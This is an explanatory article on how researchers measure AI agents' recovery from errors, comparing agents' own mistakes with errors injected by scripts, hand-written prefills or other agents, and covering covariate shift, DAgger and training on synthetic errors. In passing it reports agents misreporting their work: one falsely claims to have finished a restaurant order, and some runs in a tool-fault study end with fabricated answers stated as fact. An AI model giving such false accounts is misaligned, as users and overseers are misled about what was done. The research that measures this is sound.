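# On-policy versus artificially injected errors in studies of agent recovery

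## Errors an agent makes and errors put into its record

Error recovery is an AI agent's ability to notice a mistake partway through a task, undo its effects and still finish. AI agents are language models that operate software on someone's behalf by running commands, filling in web forms or editing files. To measure recovery, researchers need agents that have already gone wrong. Some researchers collect mistakes that agents really made, while others write the mistakes themselves or have a program corrupt correct work. Artificial mistakes are easier to produce and control, but they are useful for studying recovery only if agents respond to them roughly as they respond to real ones.

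### The agent loop

A language model takes in text, and often images, and produces text. An agent is a language model run in a loop. At each step, the model receives the user's instruction, a record of earlier steps and the latest observation, such as a screenshot or the output of a command. It writes some reasoning and then an action in a fixed format. A program outside the model carries out the action, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. This repeats until the model reports that the task is finished or the run reaches its step limit. The full record of a run (instructions, reasoning, actions and results) is called its trajectory.

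Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-Recovery*, a set of recovery tests for agents that operate a desktop computer, write the loop down formally. At step i the agent draws an action from a probability distribution,

aᵢ ∼ π(· | l, oᵢ, Hᵢ₋₁),

where l is the instruction, oᵢ the current screenshot and Hᵢ₋₁ the history of earlier observations and actions. The action then changes the state of the machine, sᵢ = T(sᵢ₋₁, aᵢ). The distribution π is the agent's policy: how likely it is to do each thing, given what it has in front of it.

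The agent receives a screenshot rather than the underlying state, so a wrong number in a saved file can go undetected for a long time. In one run that Hu and colleagues recorded, a user asked an agent built on the model Kimi-K3 to place his usual order at the restaurant Sweetgreen. The agent failed to open the order history at step 3 but continued anyway, and the error surfaced only at step 43, when the agent falsely reported that it had finished. The model's only record of its earlier steps is the history, so if a researcher edits that history, the model continues from the edited version.

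Lim, Jang and colleagues (2026) object to measuring recovery by letting agents work and counting how often they recover from whatever goes wrong. In *AndroidFlux*, a recovery benchmark for agents that operate phones, they argue that failures then arise only by chance, that reaching each one takes a whole run, and that the final score covers the whole run rather than the steps where recovery succeeded or failed. Runs are also slow. In the work of Hu and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 37.6 minutes on an ordinary desktop task. Better agents also produce fewer failures. Of the 2,250 test states in that work, 69 came from GPT 5.5 and 683 from OpenCUA-72B, a much weaker agent.

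Recovery rates are also hard to compare between agents. Two agents working on their own make different errors, so a difference in how often they recover may only reflect which errors they made. Researchers therefore start each agent from the same situation, in which something is already wrong, usually without telling it so, and watch what it does.

### One task, five sources of error

Suppose a user asks an agent to reorder the award trophies on last year's invoice. The folder holds invoices from several years. Last year's lists ten trophies, one to a line, and the invoice from the year before lists eight. In a correct run, the agent opens the right invoice, counts ten lines, adds ten trophies to the cart on the shop's website, checks the address and places the order. A researcher who wants to see how the agent copes with a wrong quantity can produce the error in at least five ways.

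The easiest error to inject is a random corruption. A script changes a digit in the record of a correct run, so that the agent's line count becomes 40, for example. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) used rules of this kind on multiplication problems. One rule replaced a random digit of an intermediate result, and another added a random whole number between −10 and 10.

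The researcher can instead write the mistake by hand. The record might then contain the sentence "The invoice lists ten trophies, but one looks like a spare, so I will order nine." Text that someone else places in the model's turn for the model to continue is called a prefill. This one seems sensible enough to a person, but the agent might never have written it.

With resampling, the tested agent produces the wrong count itself. The researcher cuts the record off just before the counting step, has the agent generate that step again a hundred times, and keeps an attempt in which it wrongly counts nine.

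The researcher can also use a run that actually failed. Suppose a different agent attempted the task, opened the wrong year's invoice and put eight trophies in the cart. The researcher restores that moment by replaying the recorded actions from the start, then gives the tested agent the restored machine and the history. This is a cross-agent takeover. The same procedure is a self-takeover if the failed run was the tested agent's own, for example one where it skipped a line and put nine trophies in the cart.

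The errors invented for those two failed runs resemble ones an agent has made on its own. Hu and colleagues recorded an agent called EvoCUA-32B reading a list of ten award categories, counting nine, and ordering nine trophies. On another task, the same agent had the 2023 and 2024 tax returns on screen and opened the 2023 one, although the user wanted the most recent.

These sources differ in two separate properties, so they don't fit on a single scale from fake to real. An error is natural if some agent made it unprompted while trying to do the task, and injected if the experimenter put it there by hand, by rule or with the help of another model. An error is on-policy for the agent under test if that agent made it, or would plausibly make it, in this context, and off-policy if the agent would be unlikely to make it there. In the notation above, this second property depends on the probability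 of the erroneous action under π.

| Source of the error | What the tested agent inherits | Natural or injected | On-policy or off-policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random corruption | A record that gives 40 | Injected | Off-policy, barring coincidence |
| Written by hand | A record that gives nine, with an invented reason | Injected | Usually off-policy |
| Resampled from the tested agent | A record that gives nine, in the agent's own words | Natural, though the researcher picked it out | On-policy |
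| Another agent's failed run | Eight trophies in the cart, from the wrong invoice | Natural | Off-policy, unless the tested agent slips the same way |
| The tested agent's failed run | Nine trophies in the cart | Natural | On-policy |

People misclassify the fourth row more often than the others. Nobody staged the wrong invoice, so the error is natural, but a stronger agent might open the right file every time, and the test would then put it in a state it would never have reached. The usual terms make this easy to miss. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines policy-induced errors as mistakes that come from the agent's own actions during a run. It then gathers such mistakes from twelve agents and gives them to whichever agent is under test, so the tested agent is often recovering from an error that another agent's policy produced.

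Off-policy errors can still be realistic. Lim and colleagues point out that some deployed systems give easy tasks to a small, cheap model and pass the unfinished work to a stronger one when the small model stalls. The stronger model then has to fix mistakes it did not make, and a cross-agent takeover is the right test of that ability. It is a doubtful test of how an agent handles its own mistakes, because the situations in the test differ from those the agent would face in use, a mismatch statisticians call covariate shift.

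Whether text is on-policy doesn't depend simply on who wrote it. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025) studies what happens when researchers insert sentences into a model's written reasoning. It counts an insertion as on-policy only if the model could plausibly have produced it from the preceding text. It classifies handwritten sentences as off-policy, along with sentences the same model wrote in a different context. But a researcher who knows an agent well might write by hand exactly the error it tends to make, and that error would be both injected and on-policy.

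### What an error changes

An error's origin is separate from what the error alters. In the trophy task, an error can alter the state of the environment, so that the cart contains nine trophies. It can alter the visible history, so that the agent reads that it counted nine. It can also alter the attributed author, meaning who appears from the history to have made the mistake.

A real error normally changes both the environment and the history, and the two agree, but an injected error may change only the history. Suppose a script changes a quantity in the record from 10 to 40. If the agent has already filled its cart, the cart still holds 10 items, so the agent can notice the mismatch by looking at the screen and has nothing to undo. If the agent hasn't reached the shop yet, it may put 40 items in the cart, and then it has a real mistake to correct. Two studies can therefore both report injecting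 a wrong value and still give agents quite different problems.

Experiments can separate the three. *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025), from Letta, a company that builds agents, describes three ways to hand over another agent's failed work: the damaged environment alone, the environment with a summary of the earlier actions, and the environment with the full list of actions. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) varies only the attributed author, presenting the same error either as the user's or as the model's own.

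An agent's record can contain mistakes that look like its own but were made by another agent. When Lim and colleagues pass one agent's failure to another, they rewrite the earlier steps in the receiving agent's format and don't mark them as another agent's work. This gives every agent the same starting point, but the results may not apply to systems that openly hand work from one model to another.

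### Faults outside the agent

Some failures are environment faults, such as a website timing out or a database being locked, rather than mistakes by the agent. The chance of a server timing out doesn't depend on which model called it. An injected timeout therefore only needs to look and behave like a real one, while an injected mistake needs to be something this agent would have done at that point.

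Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, built a test environment, RetryRealistic, to study that smaller question. Agents work in a sandbox with eight tools, which act on real files with real permissions, a real database, a local web server and a restricted command line. Each of the 30 tasks has a known right answer and a planned way around the fault. For each task, the designers specify which call will fail by naming a tool and sometimes part of its arguments, and the fault occurs on the first call that matches.

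There are nine kinds of fault, each with a rule for what happens when the agent retries. Timeouts, network errors and locked databases are transient, so a repeated call succeeds half the time. The other six, such as a missing file or a refused permission, persist however often the agent tries. Some of the faults are real. To produce a refused permission, for example, the designers lock the file and let the operating system return the error.

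Across 2,100 runs with four agents, 45.6% ended in a correct answer, 37.1% in an honest report of failure or no answer, and 17.3% in a fabrication, meaning a wrong or unsupported answer stated as fact. Agents got the right answer in 60.0% of runs with a timeout but only 6.6% of runs with a refused permission. So even for faults unrelated to the agent's policy, the averages depend on which faults the designers chose, in what proportion, and which repairs they allow. The sandbox normally stops agents from changing file permissions. When Kaynar and colleagues lifted that block, the agent built on DeepSeek-V4 went from 9.7% to 81.9% correct on the permission faults, while the score of the one built on Llama-3.1-8B barely changed.

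Faults and mistakes are not entirely separate. In 118 of the 2,100 runs, the agent never made the call that would have set off the fault, so whether an agent meets a fault depends somewhat on its policy. A fault can also prompt a mistake. One agent asked a database for revenue figures and received only half the rows because the experimenter had cut the data short. The agent trusted the data, added up the rows and reported a total of $32,000 when the answer was $48,750. When the tool returned partial data like this, 38.3% of runs ended in fabrication, the highest share for any fault.

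Some benchmarks group errors that depend heavily on the agent's policy with errors that hardly depend on it. *ParaRecover* (Guan, Yin and Shen, 2026) includes timeouts, wrong tool choices and wrongly ordered steps among its 14 error types, so an average over all 14 mixes the two kinds.

### Recognition, repair and recovery rate

Recovery consists of recognition, which is noticing that something is wrong, and repair, which is undoing its effects so that the task can succeed. An agent that writes "the invoice lists ten but I ordered nine" has recognised its error. If it then amends the order, it has also repaired it. An agent can recognise an error without repairing it. It can also repair an error without visibly recognising it, for example by routinely resetting the quantity from the invoice before it pays. Some errors can't be repaired, because the shop has shipped the order or the email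 has gone out. Lim and colleagues keep only errors that an agent could still recover from, which by itself raises the recovery rates they report.

The recovery rate is the share of error states from which the agent still succeeds. Studies define success differently, so their rates are rarely comparable as they stand. Wu and colleagues cut a calculation off right after the wrong step, then check whether the next step is a set phrase admitting a mistake and whether the step after it is correct. In AndroidFlux, the agent must undo the damage and complete the rest of the task, and a partial repair counts as failure. Hu and colleagues score recognition separately, by having a language model read the agent's reasoning after the takeover for any sign that the agent doubts the earlier work. For completion, they count a case as solved if any one of three attempts succeeds. Under that rule, an agent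 with a one-in-five chance of success on each independent attempt would be counted as solving a case about 49% of the time.

Whether artificial errors can stand in for real ones depends on resemblance, noticeability and bias. Artificial errors resemble natural ones if they are of the same types, occur at the same points in a task, and stay hidden as long. Noticeability is a separate question, because the wording or context of an artificial error can make it easier or harder to notice even if its type is right. Bias is how far, and in which direction, the recovery rate measured on artificial errors differs from the rate on the agent's own. The bias could go either way. An order for 40 trophies may be so odd that any agent stops to check it, which would raise the measured rate. But an agent that skipped a line and counted nine could find its mistake by rereading its reasoning. A number inserted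 by a script has no such reasoning behind it, which would lower the measured rate.

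## Covariate shift and an agent's own error states

The concern about testing agents on mistakes they did not make comes from imitation learning, in which a program, the learner, copies the decisions of an expert, such as a human driver or a larger language model. In the simplest method, behaviour cloning, researchers record what the expert does in each situation and train the learner to predict it. But the learner's actions affect what it sees next, so one wrong action may put it in a situation that the expert never reached, with no examples of what to do there. This is another case of covariate shift, here between training and use.

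### How errors compound

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the standard analysis. A task takes T steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1, where 1 might stand for a wrong action. The learner disagrees with the expert in a share ε of the situations that the expert visits. If J(π) is the expected total cost of a run under policy π, and π* is the expert's policy, then

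J(π) ≤ J(π*) + εT².

At each of the T steps, the learner has a chance of roughly ε of leaving the expert's path. Once it has left, its training doesn't constrain what it does, so in the worst case it errs at every remaining step, of which there are at most T. This gives a worst-case total of T × ε × T = εT² expected errors. A learner that returned to the path right after each mistake would make only about εT.

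Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which costs really do grow this way. Imagine a learner that keeps track of whether a switch is on or off by updating its previous answer, and gets the update wrong 1% of the time. One slip makes every later answer wrong until another slip happens to cancel it. The expected number of wrong answers is

T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)) / (4ε) + 1/2.

| Steps (T) | Expected slips (εT) | Expected wrong answers | Worst-case bound (εT²) |
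|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 9.4 | 25 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 28.7 | 100 |

Early mistakes matter most because they can affect more steps. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, prove a similar bound for dialogue systems trained on fixed transcripts. The bound weights each turn's deviation in proportion to the number of turns left, so in a 50-turn conversation, a deviation on the first turn counts 50 times as much as the same deviation on the last. Their example is a maths tutor trained on flawless transcripts. When the tutor makes a small logical slip and the pupil objects, the conversation no longer resembles any the tutor was trained on.

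### DAgger

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which collects training examples from the situations that the learner itself reaches:

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains on the recording.
2. The learner performs the task, making its own mistakes.
3. The expert labels every situation the learner reached with the action it would have taken there.
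4. The researcher adds these labels to all the earlier ones, retrains the learner on the whole collection and returns to step 2.

After the last round, the researcher keeps the version that performs best in validation. In early rounds, the expert can take some of the actions, because a poor learner would otherwise end up in situations that a better one never encounters.

With enough rounds, at least one of the resulting policies satisfies

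J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε_N + O(1).

Here ε_N is the lowest average error that any single policy can achieve across the situations from all N rounds, and O(1) is a constant that does not grow with T. The quantity u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. If the expert can repair any mistake within a few steps, u is small and the cost grows in proportion to T. With u = 2 and an error rate of 1%, the extra cost of a 100-step task is 2 plus the constant, compared with a worst case of 100 under behaviour cloning.

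So the guarantee depends on whether mistakes can be repaired. If they can't, u may be as large as T, and the bound is quadratic again. The proof also assumes an expert who can label any situation, a number of rounds that grows roughly with uT, and a strongly convex loss, which neural networks generally don't have. Unlike ε, ε_N is measured on the situations the learner itself reaches, where the expert's choices may be harder to predict.

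### Exposure bias in text generation

Language models can have the same mismatch. In standard training, a model predicts each word of a human text from the true words before it. When it generates text, it predicts each word from its own earlier words instead. Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, warn that errors can build up quickly as a result. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, call the problem exposure bias.

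Bengio and colleagues' scheduled sampling begins training with the true words and gradually replaces them with the model's own. It resembles DAgger, but no expert looks at what the model has written, and the training target remains the next word of the original text. Ranzato and colleagues describe a problem this can cause. If the original is "I took a long walk" and the model has written "I took a walk", the model has to learn to write "walk" again. An expert would have supplied a sensible continuation.

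Researchers disagree about how much harm exposure bias does. He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, trained a model on Wikipedia articles, gave it different openings and scored its continuations. Replacing the model's own openings with real ones changed the score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference texts, by at most 0.3%, and the effect did not grow as the openings lengthened from 20 to 60 words. Artificially damaging the openings by shuffling them had a larger effect. Continuations of real openings scored 5.9% higher than those of shuffled ones at 20 words, and 10.2% higher at 60. Even so, the model wrote fairly normal text after shuffled openings, an ability He and colleagues call self-recovery. By contrast, Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, found that a model's own errors do accumulate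 and make its text worse.

The Wikipedia experiment is an early comparison of a model's own departures from its training data with artificial ones. It is only loosely relevant to agents because an opening written by the model may not contain a mistake, and the model has no task to fail when it writes open-ended prose.

### When cloning avoids the quadratic cost

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the quadratic growth in error can be avoided. They study learners trained with the logarithmic loss, the standard loss for language models, which penalises a learner more heavily the less probability it gave to the expert's choice. They bound the chance that learner and expert disagree anywhere in a run, rather than the error rate per step. For a deterministic expert, this chance is the same whether it is measured on the expert's runs or the learner's,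 because the two are identical until the first disagreement. The analysis therefore needs no correction for the change of situations.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's shortfall satisfies

J(π*) − J(π) ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n,

where J now stands for total reward, R is the largest total reward a run can earn, n is the number of recorded expert runs and |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from. If every step earns up to one point, R equals T and the shortfall grows linearly with the length of the task. If only final success counts, R is 1 and the length drops out altogether. None of this contradicts Ross and colleagues. A learner that errs in a fixed 1% of the expert's situations can still suffer the quadratic cost. The newer result concerns how rarely a learner will disagree with the expert after n demonstrations.

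It rests on three assumptions. The learner must be able to represent the expert's policy exactly, and it must use the same parameters at every step, so that a longer task doesn't require a more complicated learner. The expert must also be deterministic, because the number of demonstrations needed can still grow quadratically if the expert chooses partly at random. In their experiments, Foster and colleagues gave the learner the same network architecture as the expert. The gap between learner and expert did not grow with the length of the run in a simulated walking task or an Atari game, but it did in a task about closing brackets, where longer sequences require a more complex expert.

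A small language model copying a much larger one may well violate the first assumption, and experts that sample their actions violate the third. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) covers learners that cannot represent the expert. In the worst case, next-token prediction then multiplies the unavoidable error by a factor that grows with the length of the sequence, and an efficient method is unlikely to do much better. The known corrections also have demanding conditions. Those in *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) require that the expert encounter the learner's situations often enough, and that a mistake be repairable in one step. So we can't tell from theory alone how badly covariate shift affects a particular agent.

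### Students and experts in software engineering

*Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) measured covariate shift in agents that fix software bugs. The expert was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The students were two smaller models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, that had been trained by behaviour cloning on Claude's runs. The researchers picked ten bugs at random and generated 50 runs with each model.

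For each turn, they converted the history so far into a list of 4,096 numbers with an embedding model, which gives similar texts similar numbers. They then took groups of ten histories, fitted a Gaussian distribution to each group, and averaged the Fréchet distance between student groups and expert groups. In its usual squared form, this distance is

d² = ‖μₛ − μₑ‖² + Tr(Σₛ + Σₑ − 2(ΣₛΣₑ)^½),

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the student's (s) and expert's (e) embeddings. It is zero if the two distributions coincide, and it grows as their centres or spreads move apart.

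The distance dipped until about turn 10, then rose sharply until turn 30 and steadily after that. It stayed very low between random subsets of the expert's own runs. This is good evidence that students drift away from the expert even after training to imitate it, but weaker evidence that their mistakes compound. The measure doesn't separate mistakes from harmless differences in approach. It also compares whole histories, so an early deviation still counts even if the student later recovers. Ten points are also very few for estimating a spread in 4,096 dimensions.

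Lauffer and colleagues then built training data from the situations the students reached. In their method, on-policy expert corrections, the student starts a run and the expert takes over at a random turn between 0 and 30. The expert sees the history in its own format and isn't told that another model produced it. In one run, the student spent 29 turns rereading the same files looking for a bug in YamlLint, a program that checks configuration files. The expert then found the bug, fixed it and tested the fix. The researchers kept only runs whose final code passed the tests, removed those with long repetitive loops, and trained the student only on the expert's turns.

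On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, the larger student solved 31.2% before this training and 40.0% after training on 961 corrected runs and 2,000 full expert runs. Training on 3,000 full expert runs gave 36.0%, so replacing about a third of the demonstrations with corrections raised the score by four points. Also training the student on its own turns lowered the score to 31.8%. The student benefited from seeing how an expert acts in situations the student created, but not from copying its own actions that led to them. Later takeovers seemed to help slightly more (32.6% for turns 16–30 against 31.0% for turns 0–6), but the difference is only eight problems.

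Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, stay closer to the original algorithm. At every turn they choose at random whether the student or the teacher acts, and the teacher labels every situation reached. Students with 4 and 8 billion parameters solved 27.3% and 29.8% of SWE-bench Verified, 3.9 and 3.6 points more than with the best alternative training method. That alternative also trains on situations the student reached, so the margin can't be attributed to training on them. It may come from the teacher's turns, which stop weak students from ruining a run early.

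In hardware testing, *LLM4Cov* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a student model's intermediate failures differ substantially from those in data its teacher generates. In its method, the student writes test programs and the teacher repairs the worst ones. A student trained in stages, first on the teacher's repairs and later on its own, scored 5.3 points higher than its teacher.

### Do past errors cause new ones?

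The compounding argument depends on the assumption that a learner errs more often once it has gone wrong. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a task that needs almost no skill. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn, the user supplies one word, and the model adds that word's number to a running total and replies with the new total. A turn counts as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong.

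If a model had a constant 99% chance of getting each turn right, half its runs would still be free of errors after about 69 turns. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn, yet fewer than half of its runs were free of errors by turn 15. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as runs went on, possibly because the history was getting longer or because it contained more mistakes.

To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy on turn 100. With no errors in the history, accuracy was still lower than on the first turn, so length alone lowers accuracy somewhat, though the largest models, such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect. As the share of wrong answers rose, accuracy fell consistently, including in the largest models. They call this self-conditioning. One explanation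 they offer is that a language model tends to continue the pattern in its context, including a pattern of mistakes.

Qwen3 models that reason before they answer did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Ignoring earlier answers works for a running total, which a model can recompute from the list of words, but it won't help an agent that has already put the wrong item in a cart. Asking models to recheck their totals gave mixed results.

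Despite the name, the mistakes in these edited histories were injected. The experiment is good evidence that wrong answers in a model's history can cause new ones, but it doesn't show whether a model's own mistakes do so to the same degree. It also doesn't measure repair, because a model gets no credit for correcting an old total. Sinha and colleagues also describe how hard it is to inject errors when the history includes written reasoning. If they change only the final answer, the reasoning contradicts it, and the experiment then tests how the model handles contradictions. When they used a program to generate flawed reasoning instead, accuracy still fell as errors increased, but they had to decide what kind of error to insert and where.

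They also read annotated failures from more realistic agent tasks. They estimate that about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in text) and 33% on WebShop (online shopping) resembled self-conditioning. These figures are less convincing than the experiment because an agent that repeats a mistake may be copying its earlier behaviour, or the weakness that caused the first mistake may have caused the next one too.

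### Injected errors as a covariate shift

For a test of recovery, the relevant question is where the error states come from. Let r(s) be the chance that an agent recovers from error state s, which includes both the environment and the history. In use, the agent's recovery rate is the average of r(s) over the error states it gets itself into, a distribution d. A researcher who injects errors draws states from a different distribution, q, and so measures a different average:

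recovery rate in use = E_{s∼d}[r(s)], measured recovery rate = E_{s∼q}[r(s)].

Behaviour cloning trains a learner on situations the expert encounters, but the learner then acts in situations its own policy produces. A test with injected errors has a similar mismatch, since the experimenter determines the distribution of error states, q, which may differ from the distribution the agent reaches on its own, d. In a cross-agent takeover, q comes from the other agent's policy. Average recovery is the same under q and d if the two distributions are close, or if the agent recovers equally well from every error state. Reweighting the types of error can correct part of a mismatch, but only for types that the test includes.

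The bounds above can't be used to predict whether the measured rate will be too high or too low. They are upper limits on the damage from unfamiliar situations that assume the worst about how the learner behaves there, and real agents may do much better. One reason to expect agents to cope better with their own errors is that an agent trained on its own runs, as in reinforcement learning, has met its usual mistakes many times and may never have met the injected ones.

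The reverse could also hold, because the policy that made a mistake also has to notice it. If an agent opened the wrong file because it misread a screenshot, it may misread the screenshot again when it checks, while a mistake inserted by a script may be unrelated to the agent's weaknesses. A different model might therefore do better with the same history. When Claude took over the larger student's runs in the work of Lauffer and colleagues, 62.3% ended in a working fix, compared with 36% when the student worked alone on problems from the same collection. But Claude is also the stronger programmer, and the takeovers came at random turns rather than after known mistakes. Separating the two explanations requires an experiment that gives the same agent both its own errors and errors from another source that are equally hard to repair.

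## Training on artificial errors and testing on the model's own

Wu and colleagues came close to running such an experiment. They gave small language models errors generated by a script and errors made by a nearly identical model, then compared how often the models noticed and corrected each kind. But their main interest was training, and they had taught the models to correct the script's errors before the comparison, so the result is limited evidence about tests of recovery.

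Wu and colleagues took the idea of training on artificial errors from self-driving cars. To keep a driving program in its lane, its developers shifted the camera's position at random during training and taught the program to steer back. Wu and colleagues wanted to teach models to recover from errors in written reasoning in the same way. Models can already learn to correct themselves through reinforcement learning, in which they make their own attempts and learn from the ones that succeed, but this takes a lot of computing power.

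### Teaching models to correct inserted errors

The three models were Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-1B, all tiny by current standards. One task was to multiply two four-digit numbers, and the other was 4×4 Sudoku, in which each number from 1 to 4 appears once in every row, column and 2×2 box. The model solutions for Sudoku filled a cell only when exactly one number could go there.

For each model and task, Wu and colleagues trained two versions. One learned only from correct worked solutions. The other learned from a mix in which 80% of the solutions were correct and 20% contained between one and four errors, at steps that the script chose at random. For each error, the script replaced a correct step with three new ones:

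1. a wrong version of the step
2. the sentence "Ah! I made a mistake"
3. the original, correct step.

Their example is 1234 × 5678. The solution multiplies 1234 by 8, 7, 6 and 5, which gives 9872, 8638, 7404 and 6170, then adds the results with the right number of zeros. The first sum is 9872 + 86380 = 96252. In the ten-thousands column, the 8 and a carried 1 make 9. The script replaces this 9 with 10 and writes 106252. The solution then flags the mistake, gives the correct sum of 96252 and continues to the right answer, 7006652.

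Training on wrong steps could teach a model to make them. To avoid this, Wu and colleagues used loss masking, which leaves chosen text out of the quantity that training minimises. Let x be the problem, s₁, s₂ and so on the correct steps, s′ᵢ the wrong version of step i, and r the admission. An inserted error then contributes

−log P(r | x, s₁…sᵢ₋₁, s′ᵢ) − log P(sᵢ | x, s₁…sᵢ₋₁, s′ᵢ, r).

The wrong step appears only as context, so the model learns what to write after an error without learning to write the error.

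### How closely the inserted errors matched real ones

To make the script realistic, Wu and colleagues trained models on correct solutions, read through the mistakes those models still made, and wrote rules to imitate them. Multiplication had six rules, and carry errors made up half of the errors in addition steps. For Sudoku, half of the inserted moves were illegal, and the other half filled a cell before its number was certain. When the script inserted only illegal moves, the models didn't learn to correct errors.

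They then tested the resemblance on multiplication. They took 100 solutions in which a model trained on correct work had made a mistake, cut each off just before the first wrong step, and had the script generate 10,000 errors for that step. The script reproduced the real error digit for digit in 95.3% of cases for Qwen2.5, 96.0% for Llama-3.2 and 99.0% for gemma-3.

These figures show that the script could make the real errors, but not how often it did. If it produces a particular error with probability q, the chance of at least one match in 10,000 attempts is 1 − (1 − q)^10,000, which is 95% even when q is 0.03%. Wu and colleagues therefore estimated q as well. It was above 15% for 70% of Qwen2.5's errors and for 30% of gemma-3's, which is high considering how many wrong numbers a model could write.

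Both measures hold the position of the error fixed, because the script ran at the same step where the model had gone wrong. In training, the script picked steps at random, whereas a model's own errors probably cluster at the steps that are hard for it. Wu and colleagues tried more complicated ways of choosing the steps and saw no improvement, which is some evidence that position doesn't explain the results that follow.

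### The drop on real errors

In the main comparison, the models trained on inserted errors had to continue solutions cut off right after an error. The continuation had to acknowledge the mistake (recognition) and then give the right step (correction).

| Model and task | Measure | Script's errors | Real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | Recognition | 94% | 8% |
| gemma-3, multiplication | Recognition | 83% | 20% |
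| Qwen2.5, multiplication | Recognition | 100% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | Correction | 99% | 40% |

Recognition and correction both fell sharply for every model on both tasks, except that Qwen2.5 still recognised most real errors in multiplication. The script matched Qwen2.5's errors more often than the other models', so a closer match may have helped. But Qwen2.5 is a specialised maths model, and three models are too few to tell.

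The training also did little to improve final answers. It raised accuracy by less than five points on multiplication. On Sudoku, it added about ten points for Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.2 and nothing for gemma-3.

Wu and colleagues added Sudoku because checking a multiplication step is about as hard as doing it, which might have explained the weak results. A Sudoku move is much easier to check than to find, yet Qwen2.5's error recognition fell furthest on Sudoku. Part of that fall may come from how errors were defined. A move counts as wrong if the cell could still have taken another number, even if the model guessed the right one, and such a move breaks no visible rule. The coverage test did not include Sudoku, so it is also unclear how well the script's Sudoku errors matched the model's own.

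### Admitting a mistake and repeating it

Models often admitted a real mistake and then made it again. In the example above, a model would write 106252, admit the mistake, and write 106252 again. Making the models' word choices more random did not significantly change how often they corrected errors.

It isn't clear how common this was. Wu and colleagues write that when a model recognised an error but failed to correct it, it almost always repeated the original step. But they also write that Qwen2.5 repeated the error in 25% of the multiplication cases it failed to correct. By their figures, it recognised 78% of the errors and corrected 40%, so it had recognised 63% of the errors it failed to correct (38 of every 60). If it repeated nearly all of those, the repetition rate should be about 60%, not 25%.

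They suggest that a model may learn one process for computing a step and another for checking it, without learning to use the check to change the computation. The training examples would not have required this, because the script mostly corrupted steps that the model could already do. The model could therefore write the correct step after the admission by computing as usual. But when the model makes a real error, its usual computation has produced the wrong step.

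*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar gap between how often a model tries to correct itself and how well it succeeds. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write responses with an off-topic start, an admission of the mistake and then a proper answer. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on these responses with the off-topic part masked, then pushed the model off topic by altering its internal activations. The more of these examples it had trained on, the more often it restarted its answer, but its corrections did not become effective. The researchers tried only one training recipe, and the test errors again came from a different source than the training errors.

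### What the drop measures

The experiment shows that a skill learned on artificial errors transfers poorly to real ones. It doesn't show that artificial errors are easier to notice, because the models had practised on those and not on real ones. An agent without that practice might notice both kinds equally often, or might notice real errors more often. A fair comparison would use models that had practised on neither kind. Wu and colleagues did test versions trained only on correct solutions, but these showed no ability to correct errors, so they provide no baseline.

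The real errors came from the tested model's sibling, a version of the same model trained only on correct solutions, rather than from the tested model itself. The two probably make similar mistakes, but training on inserted errors may have changed which steps the tested model gets wrong. The problems with real errors may also differ in difficulty from those with inserted errors. Qwen2.5's sibling got 92% of multiplications right, so its errors come mostly from the remaining 8%, while the script could corrupt a solution to any problem.

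The result still shows the risk of training and testing on the same kind of artificial error. On a test built with this script, Qwen2.5 would have appeared to correct 99% of multiplication mistakes, but it corrected 40% of real ones.

### Errors written by language models

A more flexible error generator, such as a language model, might narrow the gap. Wu and colleagues tried this in early experiments, but the outputs often contained an announcement of the mistake or a mistake that looked unnatural. More examples in the prompt might have helped, though Wu and colleagues point out that choosing examples to get the right mix of errors is much like writing a script by hand. In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2025) avoided errors written by GPT-4 because they saw no evidence that it could produce errors and corrections reliably.

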